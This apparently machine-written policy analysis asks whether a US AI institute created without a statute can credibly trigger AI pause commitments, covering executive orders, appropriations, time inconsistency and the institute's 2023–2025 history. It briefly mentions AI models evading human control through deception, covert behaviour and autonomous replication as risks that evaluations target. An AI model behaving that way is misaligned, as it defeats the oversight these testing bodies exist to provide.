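# Can an AI institute created without a statute make credible pause commitments?

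## Executive orders, statutes and credible pause commitments

A pause commitment is a promise to stop or delay the training or release of advanced AI models once a stated condition holds. Such promises normally come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, but these companies have good reason to want somebody else to judge whether the condition holds. In the United States, the obvious candidate is an institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. The department set up the institute after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and since autumn 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for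 Super Intelligence. Congress has passed no law establishing it. Whether developers could rely on a promise from such a body depends largely on how American government offices are created and closed, and on why people break promises they made sincerely.

### How a federal body begins and ends

A federal body is most secure when it rests on a statute, a law that Congress passes and that only another law can repeal. The Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court as crediting Congress with "plenary control over the salary, duties, and even existence of executive offices". In 1973 President Nixon tried to close the Office of Economic Opportunity, an anti-poverty agency, although Congress had required it to run its grant programmes until June 1975. His budget message asked for no money for the office in the coming fiscal year, and the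 head of the office told grant recipients to begin winding down. A federal district court stopped the closure, holding that a duty to carry out a programme gives an agency head no power to discontinue it, and that the plan to terminate the office was unlawful without new legislation. The principle is clear, but the Congressional Research Service describes the case law as limited.

An executive order is a written directive from the president to federal agencies. Its legal force comes from the president's own constitutional powers or from powers delegated by Congress (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*). An order does not lapse when the president who signed it leaves office, but a successor can revoke it immediately without consulting Congress. In April 1992, George H. W. Bush ordered most federal contractors to post a notice telling employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked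 that order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked the younger Bush's order in January 2009. All three made these revocations within about a month of taking office.

Congress can make an order more durable by writing its terms into statute. It did so with a series of sanctions on Russia, and a president who wants to end those sanctions now has to follow the procedure in the statute. Congress can also deny an order funding. For years its spending laws barred the government's personnel office from using funds to establish a legal unit that Franklin Roosevelt had ordered in 1943. Repeal is rarer, since a president who likes the order can veto it. Richards cites one study suggesting that Congress has modified fewer than 4% of executive orders.

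Department heads can set up offices without an executive order or a specific statute, and many offices exist on this basis. They use powers that Congress granted long ago, chiefly a "housekeeping" law, 5 U.S.C. § 301, which lets them make rules for running their departments. The Secretary of Labor used that law and an authority to delegate to create a board with the final say in whistleblower appeals. A federal appeals court upheld the arrangement although no statute had created the board. Such an office can hold real power, but its position depends on whoever is secretary. The Secretary of Homeland Security moved the Federal Air Marshal Service out of the Transportation Security Administration in 2003 and back again in 2005. The secretary may also discontinue organisational units, but an earlier Congressional Research Service report on the department notes that this power does not cover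 units that a statute requires.

Presidents could once also, by law, submit plans to transfer, merge or abolish agencies, and a plan took effect unless one or both houses of Congress voted it down. Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency this way. Congress let the authority lapse after the Supreme Court ruled one-house vetoes unconstitutional, so a president who wants to give a new body a firmer legal basis than an executive order now needs ordinary legislation.

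The Commerce Department set up the institute after an executive order, as an office inside an agency created by statute. When Trump revoked the order, the institute lost the presidential instructions behind its work. The Commerce Secretary still had the power to keep the office open, and did, but no law required it.

Even a statute may protect less than its supporters expect, depending on whom Congress assigns the duty to. If Congress assigns a task to a bureau in one department, the president cannot move it to another department without a further law. If Congress assigns the task to the department head, as it often does, the head can usually delegate it to one subordinate and later reassign it to another. A law that required the Commerce Secretary to test frontier models would therefore protect the testing but leave the institute as exposed as before.

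### Authorization and appropriation

A federal body gets its legal existence and its money from separate acts of Congress. Authorization is the law that permits a body or programme to exist and spend. An authorizing measure can establish, continue or modify an agency, for a fixed or indefinite period, and set out its duties and structure (Congressional Research Service, 2001). It may also name a sum for each year, but only as guidance. Appropriation is the law that provides the money. Congress funds discretionary spending, about a third of the federal total, through 12 appropriation acts, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process*.

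The word "authorization" also has a narrower meaning. *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations*, a report on fiscal year 2021, uses it only for the permission to fund something, which is separate from the "organic" statute that creates an agency. An agency can continue to exist after the permission to fund it expires.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, House rules since 1837 and Senate rules since 1850 have included the principle that Congress should authorize work before appropriating money for it, and the two chambers interpret how that principle applies. In practice, Congress can and does fund work that no current law specifically authorizes. An office without a statute keeps operating this way, either by drawing on its parent agency's appropriation or by receiving its own line from Congress.

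Such a line protects a body's funding, but only until the period of the appropriation ends. *The Appropriations Process* explains that appropriations are for definite amounts, specific purposes and limited periods, and that the executive branch generally may not spend more, spend less or spend on something else. Nor may it generally shift money that Congress gave to one entity for a particular function to another entity. A body can also have a permanent statute but too little money to do its job.

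### What a pause commitment asks of a trigger body

Proposals for slowing AI on stated conditions became much more concrete in the second half of 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They wrote that every company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company to verify such commitments. It added that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support.

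Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but he also asks for legislation on speed limits and pacing, which he does not call a pause. The disagreement is partly about terminology, because a rule that holds back a training run until safeguards catch up is a promise to delay on a stated condition.

The clearest example so far comes from OpenAI's chief scientist. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued for comparing developers by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). He proposed "common limits", set partly by perplexity, that developers would commit not to cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. The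 proposal includes conditions for stopping and restarting, but it also needs a trigger body, the organisation whose finding starts or ends a pause.

Its first duty would be to declare the pause when the condition is met, even if the finding is unwelcome. This can require more judgement than checking a number. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss, the quantity behind perplexity, does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. So a developer could make a model considerably more capable without changing its pretraining loss, and a trigger body tied to that measure would have no grounds for finding that the condition had been met.

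The institute would also have to refrain from declaring a pause when the condition is not met. Officials could use the power to halt a company's main product for many purposes besides safety, and a developer that suspects they want it for a political dispute will stay out of the scheme.

Treating developers equally would be hard because their models split text into fragments, called tokens, in different ways. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Davidmanheim (2026) observed in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, published the day the proposal appeared, that an uncorrected comparison would therefore place Anthropic closer to any fixed limit. A trigger body would have to choose a correction, and every developer would know which one suited it.

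Finally, the trigger body would have to lift the pause on the terms it had announced, because a company's agreement to wait for a milestone does not cover a longer wait until officials feel comfortable.

The points above concern the institute's promise to make certain findings honestly, on time and for everyone. Developers make a separate promise to stop training or hold back a release when the finding comes. Either promise can be broken while the other is kept. The institute might declare a pause that developers ignore, or developers might be willing to stop but wait for a finding that nobody remains in post to make. In the second case the commitment fails even though no company has broken its word, because the developers' promises depended on the finding. Amodei writes in his November essay that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. That commitment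 does not depend on an outside body's finding, but it also leaves the company to judge for itself when to stop, with no independent check.

### Why sincere promises fail

A credible commitment is a promise others can rely on because the person making it will still be able and willing to keep it when doing so requires a sacrifice. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains how that willingness disappears. It showed that a government that always does what is best at the moment will often end up with worse results than one bound by a rule, even if its goals never change and it understands the economy perfectly.

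Kydland and Prescott's simplest example is a flood plain. Society would prefer that nobody build houses there, but once houses exist, the best policy is to protect them with dams and levees. The government can announce that it will never build the dams, and people who believed the announcement would stay away. But people expect the government to protect any houses that are built, so they build them, and the army engineers then build the dams. Patents pose the same problem. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone use it freely, yet inventors who expected that policy would invent less.

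The mathematics is short. Let π₂ stand for the policy in a later period, x₁ and x₂ for the choices people make in the earlier and the later period, and S for how well society does. A government that could bind itself in advance would take account of this quantity when choosing π₂:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The first factor is the effect of the expected later policy on people's earlier choices. The bracket is the value of those earlier choices to society, both directly and through their effect on later choices. When the later period arrives, x₁ is in the past and no policy can change it, so the whole term drops out of the calculation. Unless one of the factors is zero, the government now prefers a different π₂ from the one it announced. This problem is called time inconsistency.

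For a pause, π₂ is the decision to call it, and x₁ is everything that developers do beforehand. A government wants developers to expect a firm response at the limit, so that they spend on safeguards early and avoid staking their business on crossing it. But once the limit is reached, a pause would idle computing capacity, anger investors and perhaps give up a lead to a foreign rival, so officials will be tempted to grant a little more time. Developers who foresee this will commit their money as if no pause were coming, and those commitments, like the houses on the flood plain, will make a pause harder to call.

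The promise to lift a pause has a similar weakness. Before the pause, officials want developers to believe that it will end on schedule, since otherwise few would join. Once training has stopped, officials have a reason to extend the pause, because another month's delay hurts developers, while officials would be blamed for an accident after an early release.

Kydland and Prescott said that none of this requires policymakers to be stupid or evil. It happens because no mechanism makes future policymakers weigh the effect of their choices on what people decided earlier. Kydland and Prescott's remedy was to adopt simple rules, so that everyone can see a deviation, and to make the rules slow to change. They suggested that Congress might legislate economic policy rules that take effect only after two years. *Rules vs. Discretion*, a plain-language account from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis,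 also concludes that rules make policymakers' announcements believable. Kydland and Prescott would allow quick changes in emergencies, which fits AI awkwardly because somebody will claim an emergency exactly when a dangerous model, or a rival's model, arrives.

A change of government and time inconsistency are separate problems that compound each other. In the flood plain example, a government goes back on its word even though its aims have not changed. A new president may never have shared a predecessor's aims and may not feel bound by the predecessor's promise. Kydland and Prescott note that a change of administration alters people's expectations immediately, so a developer can start to discount the old promise before a new president revokes anything.

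### How reliable the trigger has to be

A small calculation shows how much reliability a developer might demand. The figures are illustrative and come from no measurement. Suppose that a developer gains B if the pause holds every rival as well, and loses L if it pauses and the trigger then lapses, leaving rivals free to go ahead. Staying out is worth zero. If p is the chance that the trigger holds for the whole pause, joining pays on average when

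pB − (1 − p)L > 0, which is the same as p > L/(B + L).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two stakes. With B = 3 and L = 9, pausing alone hurts three times as much as a shared pause helps, so the threshold is 9/12, or 0.75.

If the trigger body has a 12% chance each year of losing its mandate, the chance that the mandate lasts n years is 0.88ⁿ.

| Length of pause | Chance that the trigger holds | Does the developer join? |
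|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.88 | Yes |
| 2 years | 0.77 | Yes |
| 3 years | 0.68 | No |
| 4 years | 0.60 | No |

A yearly risk that sounds tolerable thus rules out any pause much longer than two years. A four-year pause at the same threshold would require a yearly risk below about 7%. Alternatively, the scheme's designers could cut L from 9 to 3, perhaps by letting a developer resume as soon as the trigger lapses. The threshold would then drop to 0.5, and the four-year pause would become acceptable even if the trigger body were no safer than before.

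The constant 12% annual risk is a misleading simplification, because the risk to an executive-created body jumps when the government changes. Suppose a body faces no risk for three years and then a 40% risk when a new president arrives. Its chance of lasting all four years is the same 0.60, but the timing of a pause now matters more than its length. A developer could safely join a three-year pause that ended before the inauguration, which the constant 12% would rule out, but should refuse even a six-month pause that spanned it.

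The table also assumes that a trigger body that keeps its mandate will use it. If there were only an 80% chance that officials would make the finding when needed, even the one-year figure would fall from 0.88 to about 0.70, below the threshold.

### Survival of the body, the mandate and the function

Whether the trigger "holds" depends on which kind of survival is meant, because a government office can survive in one sense and not in another. The body survives if the organisation still exists, under whatever name. The mandate survives if its official task is unchanged, and the function survives if it still does the work in practice, with the staff, money and access it needs.

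It is easy to have one of these without the others. A department head can keep an office but quickly rewrite its task. An office can keep its name and task even as its experts leave and companies stop sending it their models. A function can also survive a move to another agency, as the air marshals' did. Roosevelt's legal unit had the backing of a presidential order, but for years Congress prohibited spending to establish it.

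A developer deciding whether to join a pause cares first about the function, because it needs a finding, and second about the mandate, because officials without one may lack the standing to make a finding that rivals will accept. The survival of the body is the easiest of the three to observe but the least informative, so an estimate of p based on the number of offices that still formally exist would be too high.

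## The US AI Safety Institute from its founding to its renaming, 2023 to June 2025

### What Executive Order 14110 asked for

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and accounts of the institute often treat that as its founding. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), "a 2023 executive order established the AI Safety Institute". But in section 4.1 of the official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden gave the job of writing AI safety guidelines to the Secretary of Commerce, "acting through the Director" of NIST. Neither that section nor the next, on what companies must report, mentions an institute. Biden could have ordered one by name, since in section 4.3 he told the Secretary of Homeland Security to establish an Artificial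 Intelligence Safety and Security Board.

Section 4.1 gave NIST 270 days to prepare guidance and testing resources that developers would be free to use or ignore. NIST had to write supplements on generative AI for two of its existing guides, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and a guide on secure software. It had to start work on benchmarks for AI capabilities, especially those that could cause harm in cybersecurity and biosecurity. It also had to write procedures for red-teaming, which is structured testing to find a system's flaws, and help provide facilities for it.

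Much of the order concerns "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be made to, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The definition gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The last example dropped out of the institute's published priorities in 2025.

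In section 4.2, Biden made reporting compulsory by using the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents certain powers over industry for national defence. He directed the Commerce Secretary to make companies report their plans for training dual-use models, the measures protecting the finished models from theft, and the results of red-team tests. A company that filed its report could continue training. Until the secretary set other technical conditions, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

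### The announcement and the laws behind it

Later the same week, as ministers met in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit, the department announced that it would establish the institute "through" NIST. *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) states that the department was acting at Biden's direction and to support its duties under the order. The institute would lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". It would help to develop standards for safety, security, testing and the authentication of AI-generated content. It would also provide testing environments where researchers could study emerging risks and known impacts, and work with similar institutes in allied countries.

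Reich (2025), a Stanford political philosopher who was a senior staff member at the institute from April 2024 to January 2025, connects the decision to an earlier bargain. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, he explains that the White House had persuaded leading companies to voluntarily promise prerelease access to new models before either the order or the institute existed. Somebody in government then had to design and run the tests, and he says the institute existed chiefly for that purpose.

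The clearest evidence of the legal powers involved is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), a notice published on 2 November that invited companies, universities and non-profits to join a research consortium. The notice refers to the order several times as a source of priorities, but it cites only statutes as its legal authority. One of them, 15 U.S.C. 3710a, covers cooperative research and development agreements between federal laboratories and outside organisations, and NIST required consortium members to sign one. Another, 15 U.S.C. 278h-1, concerns NIST's work on AI. Congress enacted it as part of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, according to Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, an annotated page of the US Code. The others cover NIST's general powers.

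The notice covers only the consortium, and the department's announcement of the institute included no such list. But most of the institute's later work consisted of research agreements and voluntary guidelines, which NIST could already make under existing law. The department could therefore open or close the institute without new legislation.

### What the institute had built by January 2025

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly as the first director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Kelly came from the White House, where she had helped produce the executive order, and started in February 2024. In April the institute hired Reich and Paul Christiano on the same day. Christiano had helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback,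 which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Reich thinks he was roughly the fifth employee. By the summer the team had 20 to 25 people.

The institute had little money from the start. Reich says that Congress never authorized or funded it, and that it ran on "couch change" in the department's budget. Stanford lent him to the government and paid for him. *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, puts the institute's announced funding at $10 million, less than Britain, the European Union, Canada or Singapore had announced for theirs. The two accounts are compatible if the $10 million was a share of NIST's money and the institute had no budget line of its own. An interviewer who questioned Kelly in July 2024 put the British institute's budget at £50 million a year.

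The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published that interview as *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). It is the fullest public account of the institute's early work. Kelly said that the consortium had 280 members and had just set up task forces on subjects such as biosecurity and safeguards, and that the government had met every deadline in the order so far. The previous Friday, her department had published the final generative AI supplement and other documents that Biden had requested, along with the institute's own draft guidance on preventing deliberate misuse of advanced models. The draft contained seven objectives and 21 recommended practices. Kelly agreed with a suggestion from her interviewer, Gregory Allen, that the guidance might have force even though it was voluntary, because a bank's technology chief could ask Google or Microsoft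 whether it followed the guidance before buying a model.

The institute also relied on its British counterpart, which was larger and had started earlier. The two signed a partnership agreement in April 2024. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its June release and shared the results with the Americans under that agreement. In late 2024 the two institutes carried out their first joint evaluations, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, according to Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute*. In November the American institute helped launch an international network of similar bodies in San Francisco, whose initial members were nine countries and the EU.

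By then Biden had given the institute an explicit presidential mandate in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), issued on 24 October 2024, less than two weeks before the election. According to a White House fact sheet, the memorandum "formally designates" the institute as industry's main contact in government. In section 3.3, summarised in Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Biden directed the Commerce Department, acting through the institute, to establish voluntary, unclassified safety testing of frontier models before release. According to the Center for AI Policy, the institute had 180 days to test at least two models, which put the deadline in April 2025, three months into the next presidency. The memorandum raised the institute's standing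 within the government, but a later president could withdraw it without Congress because it was a presidential directive.

### The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

The institute's most valuable assets were the agreements with two companies it announced on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company's memorandum of understanding set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The agreements also provided for joint research on evaluating capabilities and risks, and on reducing those risks.

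NIST's announcement mentions no minimum term and no penalty for withdrawing. Reich calls the voluntary framework behind the agreements "non-coercive". He said in March 2025 that no company had left it as far as he knew, which implies that companies were free to leave. The announcement also contains nothing that would commit the government to continuing the agreements, and a new director could have stopped asking for models.

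If a test went badly, the institute planned to work with the British to give the company feedback on "potential safety improvements". The October memorandum also made the institute the main channel for passing on recommendations about reducing risks, as the R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* describes, and required it to report its findings to the president's national security adviser. The developer would still have decided whether to release the model.

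Outsiders might never have learned what the institute found. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing and did not include every frontier company. Both gaps would be serious in a body whose findings are supposed to trigger a pause, because rivals will not stop for a finding they cannot see, and a developer without an agreement has not promised even to hand over its model.

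Reich thinks the companies agreed readily because the arrangement suited them. They could say that someone else had tested their models, and if a disaster led to lawsuits, they could point to tests run by the US government. He worried that the public might take a test for a seal of approval. He recalls the staff insisting, "We are not a safety certification agency." The staff ran a narrow range of tests on specific risks and did not assess a model's ordinary uses.

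### Whether the institute could call a pause

The institute declined to certify models as safe and had no power to order their developers to stop. Kelly said in July 2024, "we're not a regulatory organization". Another part of the department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, held the authority to demand reports under the Defense Production Act. That authority covered only information, and the bureau had not yet finalised its rules.

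Allen also mentioned the open letter that had called for a pause in AI research while safety caught up, and asked Kelly what she would say to people who think safety means slowing down. Kelly replied that safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation, and that her department saw no conflict between these goals. She wanted more resources for safety so that it could keep pace with development. She did not suggest that the institute might recommend or declare a pause.

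The founding documents did not give it that role either. The order directed it to write guidelines, and the company agreements gave it access to models and a way to give feedback. The October memorandum added voluntary tests and recommendations. When Trump took office, the institute had no pause power for him to remove, and its early record offers no direct evidence of how its officials would have used one. He inherited an institute with the smaller commitment of testing models that companies volunteered and reporting the results honestly.

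### The attempt to write the institute into statute

Congress could have protected that undertaking in 2024. The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act would have formally authorized the institute. By late August, the bill had advanced far enough for Kelly to highlight its bipartisan support in an interview, Washington AI Network's *U.S. AI Safety Institute’s Elizabeth Kelly on U.S. Leadership in AI Innovation* (2024). The House had a rival bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act.

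In November the Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, compared the House and Senate bills. The House bill required the Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology, who is also NIST's director, to establish a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. The Senate bill required "the Director" to establish an Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. The Future of Life Institute noted that the Senate drafters had not specified which director they meant. Presumably it was NIST's, but elsewhere in the bill the word referred to the head of the National Science Foundation, a separate agency. This flaw was small and easy to fix. The House bill's name is more revealing, because its drafters had dropped the word "safety" well before the Trump administration did.

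Each bill named the body it would create, so if either had passed, the secretary could not have closed that body without Congress, and probably could not have renamed it either. Neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* later urged the Trump administration to work with Congress on permanent authorization, and described the institute as existing "on a temporary basis". Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, was preparing another codification bill in 2026.

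### The change of government

Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order was item (ggg) in Executive Order 14148, a bulk revocation. The institute's presidential instructions under Biden's order ended that day, but nobody had yet decided what to do about the work already under way.

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which the Federal Register (2025) published on 31 January. The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Section 5 told three White House advisers (for science and technology, for AI and crypto, and for national security) to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify actions that conflicted with the new policy or might obstruct it. The heads of the agencies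 concerned were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law".

Trump ordered the review to begin immediately but set no deadline for finishing it. In the same order, he allowed 180 days for an AI action plan and 60 days for revising two budget office memoranda. The institute was an obvious candidate for review because the Commerce Department had announced it as a way of carrying out Biden's order. Its staff had to keep working without knowing whether the White House would consider them an obstacle.

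Some staff had already left. Reich left on 17 January, mainly to use the rest of his sabbatical for his own projects but partly because he was unsure what would happen to the institute. Kelly left in early February, and the Insurance Journal (2025) reported that her exit left the institute's direction under Trump uncertain. A few others followed. In March, Reich said that these departures were voluntary, that most of the people hired under Biden were still there, and that he knew of no deliberate decision to cut the institute.

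Reich worried that the administration's staff cuts might "unintentionally disembowel" the institute, though to his knowledge this had not happened. The administration was dismissing probationary employees, recent hires with weaker job protection, across the government. The institute had recruited nearly everyone within the previous year or so, so it could have lost much of its staff without anyone in the White House making a decision about AI. Reich was a former employee with good contacts, but he was speaking only about the first weeks of the new administration, so his account does not establish how many of his former colleagues remained by June.

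On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would stay within NIST.

### Why revoking the order did not close the institute

Trump had cancelled Biden's instructions, but the Commerce Department's own decision to create the institute still stood, as did the statutes that let NIST write guidelines and sign research agreements. Closing the institute therefore required a separate decision by someone with authority over NIST.

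Trump's second order left that decision to them. It required agency heads to act, within the law, on whatever the review identified. A standard clause preserved "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency", so NIST kept its statutory powers and Lutnick kept his discretion over how to organise the work. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not lapse automatically either, because the companies had signed them with the institute and Trump had not ordered anyone to cancel them.

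Because no statute established the institute, Lutnick was able to change its name and purpose by announcement, and he could have closed it the same way. Reich argues that it survived because its tests dealt mainly with national security. Trump officials have as much reason as Biden officials to want to know whether a model helps people build biological weapons. That is a good reason to keep a testing team as long as officials find its tests useful, but it gives developers less reassurance about findings that officials would prefer not to receive.

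### The mission before and after the renaming

In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick presented the change as a break with the past. He complained that officials had long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. This description fits the institute poorly, since it had issued no regulations and its standards were voluntary. The list of tasks that follows his remarks is a better guide to what changed. The table compares it with the institute's tasks under Biden, taken from the 2023 announcement, the 2024 company agreements and the October 2024 memorandum.

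| Task | Under Biden | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Evaluate the most advanced models, for safety and trust | Lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" |
| Agreements with companies | Voluntary, with access before and after release | Voluntary, with developers and evaluators |
| Contact with industry | Main contact in government | Main contact in government |
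| Guidelines and standards | Safety, security and testing | Security guidelines, and help for industry in developing voluntary standards |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Not listed |
| Known impacts of AI | Testing environments for researchers | Not listed |
| Foreign AI systems | Not listed | Assess adversaries' systems for back doors and foreign influence, and track their adoption |
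| International competition | Not listed | Assess the state of it |
| Work abroad | Align and coordinate with allied institutes | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and ensure US dominance of standards |
| Other agencies | Partner with defence, energy and intelligence agencies | Develop and run evaluations with the same agencies, Homeland Security and the White House science office |

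The testing programme, the part that mattered most to frontier developers, survived the renaming largely intact. The purpose of the testing changed more. The word "safety" appears in the 2025 statement only as part of the institute's old name. Officials who had been aligning their methods with those of foreign institutes now had to defend American companies against foreign rules.

The focus on "demonstrable risks" is the part of the new mission most relevant to a pause. Lutnick's examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Biden's order had also listed the evasion of human control, and Reich recalls that the companies' original commitments included tests for autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Lutnick's list begins with "such as", so the new center could still study these dangers. But the mission mentions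 "covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' systems. An official who believed that an American model was slipping out of its developer's control could not have cited any line in the mission, and would first have had to argue that the risk was demonstrable. Pachocki's proposal for common limits depends on whether people can still understand and monitor AI, and much of the evidence on that is likely to be indirect.

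Observers at the time disagreed about how much had changed. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", MacKenzie reported for the group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a pivot away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards speed and global competitiveness. Obernolte later sided more with Carson, telling a House hearing that the institute had "many of the same functions" under both presidents, MeriTalk reported. The list of tasks suggests that the testing continued, as Carson said, but that its purpose changed, as Carvao said. For a developer weighing a pause commitment, how the change was made may matter more than how much changed. Lutnick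 rewrote the institute's official task in a press statement, without a vote in Congress, and a successor could do the same.

### What survived to June 2025

The table separately describes the institute's body, mandate and function after Lutnick's announcement, along with the agreements, staff and money that the function depended on. The evidence on staff and agreements is weaker than the evidence on the name and mission because it comes mainly from Reich's account in March.

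| | Did it survive? | Position in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Yes | Still an office within NIST, under a new name and still without a statute |
| Mandate | In part | Voluntary testing and guidelines kept, "safety" dropped as a stated aim, foreign AI and competition added |
| Function | Probably | Reich said in March that the team was still doing its work, and Lutnick kept model evaluation on the list |
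| Agreements | Apparently | Reich knew of no company that had left by March, and Lutnick's plan relied on voluntary agreements |
| Staff | Mostly, as of March | Director gone, most of the team still in place |
| Money | Uncertain | No secure funding of its own before or after, though MacKenzie noted that Trump's budget proposed maintaining AI research funding |

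## The case that only a statute can make a pause commitment credible

People who want Congress to write the institute into statute want to stop commerce secretaries from rewriting its mission by press statement, as Lutnick did. Applied to pauses, their argument has four parts. First, a new president can cancel an executive order alone and at once, but needs Congress to repeal a law. Second, an executive order cannot give the institute powers over private companies that Congress has not granted. Third, executive orders usually state that they create no enforceable rights, so nobody can sue if officials fail to make a promised finding. Fourth, developers and skilled staff will commit less to a body they expect to be short-lived.

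The points about repeal and staff concern durability, and the point about companies concerns power. The point about lawsuits concerns the power of outsiders to make the institute act. Congress could make the institute permanent without giving it any authority. A president could use existing legal powers to stop a company one month and let it continue the next, which would be powerful but not durable.

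### What the sponsors of codification want

Representative Jay Obernolte has made the case for stability most directly. According to MeriTalk, he told a House hearing that it was "unhealthy" for each new president to start another agency from scratch, and that the work needed a long-term mission. In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of a wide-ranging AI law that would also codify the institute. He described the draft as a step towards "a clear federal framework" in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*. Later that month he introduced a narrower bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). The House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

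Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, reintroduced their Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026. Young's announcement, *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), describes the institute as a place where companies and government experts develop voluntary standards and tests, and does not mention pauses. The House draft would also have the institute write "guidelines, best practices, and voluntary standards", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). These sponsors want to protect the work the institute already does.

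Winter and Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, go somewhat further in *Radical Optionality*. They argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but spend almost without limit on being ready to regulate well later. They say the first step towards federal testing of AI models is to establish the federal AI institute in statute and fund it "with an expanded mandate". They also suggest if-then commitments, which take effect only when a specified trigger occurs. A pause commitment has the same structure, but Winter and Bullock do not propose one, and they consider a treaty prohibiting frontier AI development bad policy.

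Amodei comes closer by calling for legislation on pacing. No sponsor therefore appears to make the full argument that a credible pause needs a statute. That argument combines the sponsors' case for stability with older political science on how lawmakers bind their successors.

### Repealing a law is harder than revoking an order

Terry Moe, a political scientist at Stanford, points out that the winners of an election do not own the agencies they create. Their opponents may take over those agencies after the next election and could then undermine them. Today's winners therefore want to protect their agencies, but a later government could remove the protection too. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001) explains that Moe's solution is legislation. Passing an American law takes the agreement of so many people that few laws pass, and few are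 undone for the same reason. In an article with Michael Caldwell, Moe wrote that "anything fortunate enough to become law is securely protected against reversal".

Murray Horn's *The Political Economy of Public Administration* (1995) argues that people who want a law will give legislators less support for it if the next legislature may take away its benefits. Legislators therefore gain by making those benefits hard to reverse.

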